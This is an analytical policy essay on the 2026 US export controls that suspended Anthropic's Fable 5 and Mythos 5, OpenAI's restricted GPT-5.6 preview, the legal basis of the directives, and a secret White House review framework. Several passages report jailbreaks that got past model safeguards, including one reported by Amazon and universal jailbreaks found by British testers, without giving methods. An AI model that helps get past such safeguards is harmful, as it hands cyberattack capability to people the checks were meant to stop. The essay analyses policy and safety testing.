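Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also argued that the jailbreak only allowed ordinary code review, which GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi could also do, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

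Anthropic's own tests supported them. The company reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others could repeat such tests. The government has not published evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

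Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to the Associated Press, but that was an exaggeration. Amazon and at least five other companies had thought the matter serious enough to call senior officials. An easy way past one safeguard might also have made officials doubt the others, even if this jailbreak did little harm.

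The experts' argument implied that if the government could force a model offline over a weakness most models shared, no developer, including OpenAI, could protect itself just by building better safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. GPT-5.6 would have done badly by that standard, because British government testers found universal jailbreaks for it before its public release. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

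### How the models came back

On 26 June, the day OpenAI announced its preview, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes some sense because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

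Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 19 days offline. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said the decision followed a review of the "diversion risks" the models now posed, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong hands.

Anthropic had made one technical change, training a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic said that CAISI, the government's testing unit, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its findings, but if it did agree that the old safeguards were that strong, the case for forcing Fable 5 offline was weaker than officials had claimed.

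The company also made four commitments to the government, some of which continued work it was already doing.

- It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
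- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of the four gives the government a veto over a release. Lutnick's description was a little broader. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases, which could mean anything from sharing test results to agreeing on a release date.

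In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. It complained that the directive had not come through such a process.

### The legal basis of the directive

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

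The law firm Mayer Brown identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

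Parts of this are settled law. Commerce may send such letters and has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Handing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 act from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

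The department can also act alone. In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick held OpenAI to a stricter standard when he told Altman to wait until more agencies had signed off on GPT-5.6.

Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user of Fable 5 sends it text and gets text back, but never receives the model's files. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a "release" of technology under the regulations, which don't treat potential access as a release. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce control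 such use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

The intelligence provision also fits the directive poorly. The provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer with no connection to any army.

Law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Writing before the letter became public, he called the legal authority plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to build cyberattack tools. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

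No court settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from the company's lawyers.

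When OpenAI was deciding, the power was therefore legally doubtful but quick to use. If Lutnick had sent OpenAI the same letter, it would probably have faced the same choice as Anthropic, because ChatGPT doesn't ask ordinary users to prove their nationality either. Even with a strong legal argument, OpenAI might have taken longer to win than the two weeks it expected to wait.

### Did the request amount to licensing?

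Strictly, a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Critics used the term more loosely, to mean that developers now needed the government's agreement in practice. On 13 June, a person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, who called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules.

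Applied to GPT-5.6, the argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI complied with a process it disliked.
2. A rival had just lost its products after resisting a similar request.
3. No agreed procedure existed.
4. The government reviewed OpenAI's customers one by one.

Altman told his staff that the preview was the fastest way to a wide release. This explanation makes most sense if he expected a refusal to cause a longer delay. If he had thought OpenAI could safely ignore the request, the fastest way would have been to launch the models for everyone on 26 June. His explanation is better evidence that OpenAI was not free to refuse than the company's stated dislike of the process, because companies often accept unwelcome terms from customers and investors.

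Even without an explicit threat, Anthropic's experience gave Altman reason to think the administration might apply the same policy to OpenAI. Lutnick signed the first letter on 12 June, and both Anthropic models were still offline when he called Altman on 24 June. An administration official told Axios on 13 June that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Less than two weeks later, a source explained the government's request by calling GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like".

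The risk of refusing depended partly on how long a ban might last. Suppose that complying would delay the general release by 14 days. If a ban lasted 19 days, as Fable 5's did, refusing would cause the longer expected delay only if the chance of a ban was above 74% (14 divided by 19). For a 60-day ban, the threshold would be 23%. In late June nobody knew when Fable 5 would return, so even a moderate risk of a ban could justify complying. This calculation counts only days, and leaves out the harm to customers who lose a product they have started to use.

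But OpenAI was in less danger than Anthropic had been. Anthropic's model was already on sale, and officials had a report of a specific jailbreak. Anthropic also had a long-running dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled the company a national security risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kahn reported that a source told Axios Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". OpenAI had no comparable dispute. Rozenshtein noted in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

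The lack of an agreed procedure fits either view. OpenAI had no rule to break, which supports the claim that it was free to go ahead. But it also couldn't predict what officials would accept, or what they would do if it refused. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, warned that unexplained export controls would make companies hold back new models out of caution. Such caution would result from pressure rather than from a requirement to get permission.

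The review of individual customers looks most like licensing. On 26 June, Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to the organisations in the annex to Lutnick's letter, and OpenAI could supply GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose names it had submitted to officials. The two arrangements were similar in practice, but only Anthropic's was legally binding. Anthropic risked prosecution if it gave unlicensed access to a foreign national outside the exemption, while OpenAI would have broken no law by adding a customer that officials disliked.

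The four premises are largely true. Together they show that OpenAI treated the government's agreement as a condition of releasing GPT-5.6, but not that officials threatened to punish a refusal. "Informal licensing" is a fair description of how this one release worked. It would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI had a legal duty to obtain permission, or that every developer now needed it for every model.

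### The case that OpenAI had a choice

The administration's defenders can cite the June order, which says it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. A White House official relied on it on 8 July, after Axios reported that the government had given OpenAI a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement to Axios, and decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also described all testing and meetings with government experts as voluntary.

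This correctly described OpenAI's legal position. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI believed in June, because the official said it when the restriction was about to end. No public account says that anyone told Altman in June that he was free to ignore Lutnick's call. The White House also had a strong motive to deny giving permission, since admitting it would have invited accusations that the administration was ignoring its own order.

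Lutnick had used different language a week earlier when he lifted the controls on Fable 5. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety. The two statements can be reconciled, because Fable 5 was under a formal licence requirement and GPT-5.6 never was. But a developer could reasonably wonder which statement would apply to its next model.

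OpenAI's own description also supports the administration's position. Roytburg and Nolan reported on 26 June that the company called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the announcement they quote referred to a request, and a company can use that word for anything from a polite suggestion to an instruction it is afraid to ignore.

The timing of OpenAI's contacts with officials is stronger evidence. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic took its models offline, so fear of the same treatment can't explain the first meetings. OpenAI also had an older testing agreement with the government and had supported voluntary vetting.

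OpenAI probably took part in the testing willingly but accepted the limit on customers under pressure. Its early cooperation shows that it was willing to let officials see the model. But it had not expected to need their approval for each customer, and it objected publicly when it did.

Altman sounded content by 9 July. He told CNBC that OpenAI had had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Smillie reported. He said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and predicted that the next release would go more smoothly. He may well have meant it, but he had another model to release and would need the same officials' goodwill, so his praise is weak evidence of how free he had felt two weeks earlier.

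### What the Supreme Court says about informal pressure

If officials had threatened OpenAI, the company might have had a claim under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. Officials can violate the amendment without issuing a formal order. Three Supreme Court cases set most of the rules for such claims.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent notices to a book distributor listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned in the notices that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what the distributor had done in response. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship and that the distributor's compliance had not been voluntary, since people "do not lightly disregard" thinly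 veiled threats from officials.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued New York's chief financial regulator. It alleged that she had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed, holding that officials may try to persuade a company, even forcefully, but may not coerce it in order to punish or suppress speech. To decide whether a message was coercive, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

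In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It found that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused particular removals or were likely to cause more.

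The table applies these rules to OpenAI. The second column shows whether the legal rule is settled. The last two columns are analysis, since no court has considered the GPT-5.6 request.

| What OpenAI would have to show | Is the rule settled? | In OpenAI's favour | Against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering an AI model is protected speech | No | Some courts have treated computer code as speech | In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech |
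| Officials made a threat, judged in context | Yes | Lutnick had the power to impose export controls and had just used it on a rival | Nobody has reported that he mentioned consequences |
| Officials meant to punish or suppress speech | Yes | The limit kept the models' answers from most of the public | The reported aim was to prevent cyberattacks |
| The pressure caused the limited release | Yes | Altman wrote that the preview replaced a planned open launch | OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons for a phased release |
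| The harm was likely to happen again, if OpenAI wanted a court order against future pressure | Yes | OpenAI had more models to release | The limit ended after 13 days, and the White House said releases were up to companies |

In a lawsuit, the hardest thing to prove would have been a threat. The only public account of Lutnick's call is a second-hand report that he warned Altman not to go ahead without more sign-offs. The case would resemble *Bantam Books* if he said that OpenAI might otherwise receive a letter like Anthropic's, but it would look more like persuasion if he only said that other agencies had questions. A lawsuit might have forced both men to testify about the call.

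Even with proof of a threat, OpenAI would have had to persuade a court that releasing GPT-5.6 was speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But OpenAI sells the answers GPT-5.6 generates and doesn't publish its code, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether such answers are anyone's speech.

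A claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would not have depended on free speech, but the act lets courts review an agency's final actions, which must normally have legal consequences, and a telephone call asking a company to wait usually has none. A formal export order does, but Congress exempted those orders from the act. OpenAI could still have argued that an order exceeded the department's powers, as Legion LegalTech did. A suit for damages against the officials would have had little chance, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow such suits against federal officers for First Amendment retaliation.

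OpenAI's decision not to sue is therefore poor evidence that it felt free to refuse. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the companies that officials had pressured did not sue either. The publishers and the gun group sued because they had lost business or services and did not depend on the officials' goodwill in the same way. A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could also have tried suing, but under *Murthy* it would have had to show that officials, rather than OpenAI, had kept it out. It would have had little evidence, since OpenAI published neither its list of proposed customers nor the government's feedback.

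## Did the delay make anyone safer, and what did it cost?

The delay may have made people slightly safer, but no published figures show that it did. The partners could have used GPT-5.6 to find many software flaws in 13 days, but most fixes take longer than that to write and install. The delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI's earlier models remained available.

### The case for a head start

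Supporters of staged releases want defenders to have a powerful model before attackers do. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos models with selected organisations, on this principle. The argument makes three claims:

1. The early partners use the model to find flaws that attackers could also find with it.
2. The software's makers fix those flaws, and users install the fixes.
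3. Attackers get the same ability only after that.

For GPT-5.6, all of this had to happen between 26 June and 9 July, with about 20 companies taking part at the start.

### What 20 companies could find in 13 days

The first 50 or so organisations in Anthropic's programme found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or roughly 25 per organisation per week. As a rough guide, 20 companies working at that rate would find about 900 in 13 days.

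That estimate is probably too high for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's partners included Microsoft and Cisco, whose products run on a large share of the world's computers. OpenAI picked from its existing business customers and did not say whether any of them maintained important software. OpenAI's customers could already use GPT-5.5, so the head start only helped with flaws that Sol could find and GPT-5.5 could not. In Irregular's tests on real products, Sol was only slightly better than GPT-5.5.

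The partners had one advantage over later customers. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also use versions of the models with relaxed safeguards, which would refuse fewer requests for security work.

It is hard to find out what the partners did with this access. In its June announcement, OpenAI did not list finding flaws among the preview's aims. Because OpenAI kept the partners' names secret, outsiders could not tell whether a fix came from the preview. Anthropic's programme is easier to judge because the company publishes a ledger of flaws.

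### Fixing takes longer than finding

The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) with a comparison from *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Count on 2 November 2026 | Flaws | What it includes |
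|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, most of it not yet checked by outside reviewers |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | Also 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 | Some flaws that maintainers have fixed without replying |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 | Only part of the known fixes |
| Fixed according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 | The 217, plus other flaws for which maintainers have published a fix |

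*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, used the smallest of these numbers, calling 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings a "staggering failure". Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. The comparison is also unfair, because nobody can fix a flaw before hearing about it, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. A fairer figure is 629 out of 5,087, or about 12%, which still leaves nearly nine in ten reported flaws with no known fix.

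The pace of fixes is more relevant to a 13-day preview. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September. The count rose to 629 by 2 November, or about 50 fixes every 13 days, across a programme that had reported flaws to 680 projects.

Human review is the bottleneck. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It also sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed some of the reports on his project. Of 34 published reports, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Severity ratings also need checking. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical,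 while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Large companies can fix their own products faster, and those fixes aren't counted in the ledger. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic benefits from such success stories, but the companies could have objected if the reports were false.

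A company that runs its own online service can fix an urgent flaw well within the 13 days of the GPT-5.6 preview. Software on other people's machines takes longer to fix because each owner has to install the update. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Even that is more than twice as long as the preview.

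### What the 2026 surge in flaws measures

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported in November that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded since January, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, which supplied the count, says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Another tracker had recorded 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

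These are counts of CVE records, which give each flaw a public identification number. Many flaws already have a fix when they get a number, so the surge shows that people are finding and reporting flaws faster, not that fixing has fallen behind. Part of the rise has nothing to do with AI. More organisations may now issue the numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks such data.

The surge in recorded cyber flaws also began before GPT-5.6 could have contributed much. The US government's database had 45,207 flaws for the year by 27 July, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026). GPT-5.6 had been available to the public for 18 days by then.

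VulnCheck reports an exploitation rate of about 1.4%, which is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period divided by the number published in the same period (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). A flaw published in 2023 but first exploited in 2026 counts toward the first number for 2026 but not the second. The rate is therefore not the share of flaws published in 2026 that attackers have exploited.

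A steady share also offers limited reassurance, because it means that if the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitations had grown by almost 100%.

A jump in attacks just after 9 July would suggest that the delay had been holding attacks back. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's list with several others, counted 674 by the end of August, so July and August averaged at most about 90 a month. That is no obvious jump, but it may have been too early to see one, because the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's total had reached 1,363 by mid-November,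 but several newer models were also on sale by then.

### Did attackers have to wait?

Attackers could look for flaws without GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 was on sale, and Techopedia reported that Anthropic said the flaw-finding behind the Fable 5 dispute also worked on Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool it said matched Mythos. If that was true, some people in China already had the capability the US government was trying to hold back, though 360 had commercial reasons to make the comparison.

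Sol's ability to build exploits was harder to get elsewhere. Even Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, completed no exploits in government tests, so attackers relying on open-weight models couldn't match Sol during the preview.

But from 1 July an attacker could instead try Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as Mythos 5. They would have had to get past its safeguards, as they would with Sol. So the limit on GPT-5.6 was the only thing keeping this level of capability from the public for about five days, rather than 13. Fable 5's safeguards may have been harder to get past than Sol's, in which case the limit mattered for longer.

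A delay can help even if the partners find nothing. Sol's clearest improvement was in exploiting known flaws, and users reduce that danger whenever they install updates. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of all vulnerable machines get a fix within 90 days, at a steady rate. About 10% of them would become safe in 13 days. If half got the fix within 30 days, 26% would. The benefit is limited to attacks by people who would have beaten Sol's safeguards straight away. Still, the extra time for updates is a stronger argument for the delay than anything the partners might have found, because it doesn't depend on who they were.

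A longer wait would protect more machines but keep the model from honest users for longer. Around this time, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote in a joint warning about AI that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to the Center for AI Safety. If they were right, a two-week delay helped only organisations that were ready to act at once.

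### Time to test the safeguards

The other argument for the delay is that it gave testers time to attack the safeguards before millions of people could. The Center for AI Safety similarly described the staggered release as a way to allow safety evaluations before the public had the model. This argument doesn't require the partners to be defenders or to fix anyone's software.

OpenAI could also have fixed weaknesses after a public launch, but it can't take back an exploit the model has already written for someone. A jailbreak that works for even a few days could therefore do lasting damage.

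Officials or OpenAI would have needed to set a standard in advance to judge whether the tests succeeded. For example, they could have required that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak within a fixed number of hours, and that the filters block no more than a fixed share of legitimate requests. Without a limit on blocked requests, OpenAI could have passed by making the model refuse nearly everything.

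By that example standard, the preview would probably have failed, because British government testers found universal jailbreaks in every round. A weaker standard, requiring OpenAI to fix every serious problem reported before launch, would have given a better result. The public doesn't know which standard officials used, if any.

### Defenders who had to wait

OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Garrity's findings give this some support from outside the company. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers were known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concluded from this that wider access to advanced models was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

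This evidence covers only flaws that researchers reported, so it can't show how many flaws attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

Defenders could also use GPT-5.5, which already supported security teams through Trusted Access for Cyber, as Neowin noted in May. A hospital's security team, for example, could keep using GPT-5.5 for another 13 days, and would have lost little if both models could solve its problem.

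Flaws are slow to fix, which weakens this complaint as much as it weakens the case for a head start. In October, security experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* called fixing flaws the real bottleneck. A team with hundreds of known flaws to repair gains little from a model that finds more. If the partners couldn't do much with a 13-day head start, other defenders didn't lose much by waiting.

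Defenders can also use a model to write fixes, so the loss is somewhat larger. In November, *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux et développe des stratégies d'exploitation* (Claessens, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents had found 948 flaws in the core of Linux and prepared fixes. OpenAI had sent several hundred of those to the Linux community, whose members still had to review them.

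### Customers and governments abroad

Foreign companies had to wait for a decision by a government they couldn't vote for and couldn't lobby as easily as American firms could. On 25 June, before the announcement, the newspaper The National asked the US State Department whether the administration's recent moves contradicted Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and its supply chains. A spokesperson replied that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive", Combs reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

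The answer covers American interests but not those of the allies, who joined the coalition partly to get reliable access to technology. The European Union joined around the time Washington was deciding who could use two American companies' best models. A European firm choosing a supplier could reasonably count Washington's control over access as a risk, even though this wait was short.

The GPT-5.6 limit was milder for foreigners than the order against Anthropic, because it did not exclude anyone by nationality. On 7 July, two days before the public launch, OpenAI said it was "expanding preview access globally", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Sol before its release, so at least one allied government could examine the model, though testing alone does not give a government a say in who may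 buy it.

The Five Eyes warning shows that the allies shared the US government's worry about AI and hacking, but not that they wanted the US government to choose which customers got GPT-5.6.

### Favoured companies and secret criteria

The preview favoured established customers, because only organisations with an OpenAI account representative could join. A start-up that bought access with a credit card was excluded, however useful its security work. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that the 20 partners had access through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers AI models to businesses, though OpenAI's announcement mentioned only its own API and Codex. If Bloomberg was right, the partners were also customers of Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies.

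OpenAI can reply that it already knew these customers, which made them quicker to vet, and that two weeks is too short for most firms to turn early access into a lasting lead. This reply is weaker for companies that build products with the models. A code editor that has tested Sol for two weeks can offer it on launch day, while a competitor without early access is still working out how to use it. Cursor and Lovable, whose executives endorsed the models in OpenAI's July announcement, had presumably tried them before the launch. It is not public whether they did so as preview partners.

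John Coleman, legislative counsel at the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, told The National that a few people would soon control a powerful technology "without democratic transparency and accountability". He was criticizing the administration's AI policy in general, but the GPT-5.6 preview is a good example of the secrecy he objected to, because neither OpenAI nor the government published its criteria for choosing partners.

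There were reasons to keep the partners' names and the technical findings secret. Hackers who wanted Sol might have attacked a small company if they knew it had early access, and they could have learned what to try from a detailed account of the government's worries. But officials could have published a rule for choosing partners, such as "companies that maintain widely used software come first," without helping any attacker.

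### Competitors who did not have to wait

The government's request did not slow Chinese developers. Delaying every American release would lend some support to David Sacks's argument that a review system would help China. A single 13-day delay matters much less, especially because Kimi K3 was still well behind Sol at building exploits.

The delay may have had a more immediate effect on OpenAI's sales. Fable 5 was back on sale for eight days while most customers couldn't buy Sol, and some may have chosen Anthropic instead, though Anthropic had just lost about 19 days of sales. Only the two companies' sales records could show which gained overall.

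### Measured and expected effects

The table separates what the public record shows from what people only hope or fear.

| Effect | Measured | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers waited | Sol went on public sale 13 days after the preview began | Fewer successful attacks |
| Partners had a head start | About 20 companies had access at first | Important flaws fixed early |
| OpenAI improved the safeguards | It worked to block the jailbreaks that testers reported | New jailbreaks become harder to find |
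| Defenders went without Sol | Those outside the preview waited up to 13 days | Flaws left open that Sol would have found |
| Foreign customers depended on Washington | Access widened globally only on 7 July | Buyers turn to suppliers outside the United States |
| Some companies had an advantage | Customers without an account representative could not join | Partners win business from competitors |

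Apart from the wait itself, most of the delay's costs are expected rather than observed, and so are its benefits. The costs can look more certain because the wait is easier to measure than the attacks it may have prevented. OpenAI could roughly estimate part of the benefit, the hacking that the delay postponed, by checking how many accounts it banned for hacking in the first 13 days after the public launch and what those users had managed to do with Sol.

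## Did later releases follow the same process?

No later release is publicly known to have followed the same process. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but kept the text secret, and there are no reports of a developer taking a model through it. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some models later in the year, apparently by their own choice. Members of Congress have proposed fixed procedures to replace requests like the one in June, but none of the proposals has become law.

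### A framework few people have read

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework called for in the June order "was complete by the deadline". The official would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Outsiders had expected to read the framework because the June order made the government's cyber test classified but not the framework. The official said that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

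White House staff went through the text with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the government did not plan to publish it. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip company Nvidia, and they agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). No report mentions a signed document.

Participants left without a copy of the final text, which they could not scan or photograph, and a month later they were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials had told companies at the August meeting that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. The text was still unpublished on 10 September,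 according to CBS News.

Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme harder to join. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not submit their models because they knew too little about the review. That matters less if the government only wants models from the few largest developers. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

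### What the framework covers

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the best public description of which models are covered, citing people briefed on the August meetings. They said a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer does not release its files, have state-of-the-art abilities, and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. One source later summed up the government's message to industry on what counted as a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

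Sol would probably have met that description. Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in the family, would have been hard to call state of the art, since it scored below GPT-5.5 on most of OpenAI's published cyber tests. A framework like this might have let OpenAI sell Luna on 26 June, but the definitions are so loose that officials could also have argued for covering the whole family.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is odd from a security point of view because a developer loses most of its control over a model once it publishes the weights. The government has less influence over the Chinese companies behind many of the best open models. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for them, and another source said it relied on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". But that doesn't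 explain why the framework also leaves out American open models.

The government's review could last up to 30 days, as in the June order. During that time, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's demand in June for sign-off from more agencies now had some basis in a written procedure.

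Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine something close to the final product, including its safeguards. But a late review leaves little time to fix a serious problem without postponing the launch.

In June OpenAI said it wanted a repeatable process. The framework set rules for keeping a model secure during the review, but in September companies still did not know who would review their models, how to approach the government, or exactly which models the framework covered. A White House official told Axios that work on implementation was continuing.

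### OpenAI slows its own model

OpenAI announced on 7 August, three days after the White House meeting, that it would delay its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two danger levels, for cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI expanded its safety tests, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

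A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". Both sides say OpenAI made this decision itself and then told the government, whereas in June it had acted at the government's request. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also required safeguards for a Critical model during development, so the company had a written reason to slow down regardless of what officials thought.

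OpenAI released Astra, the first model it rated Critical, on 3 September. A limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, got access first. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers using the API would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers.

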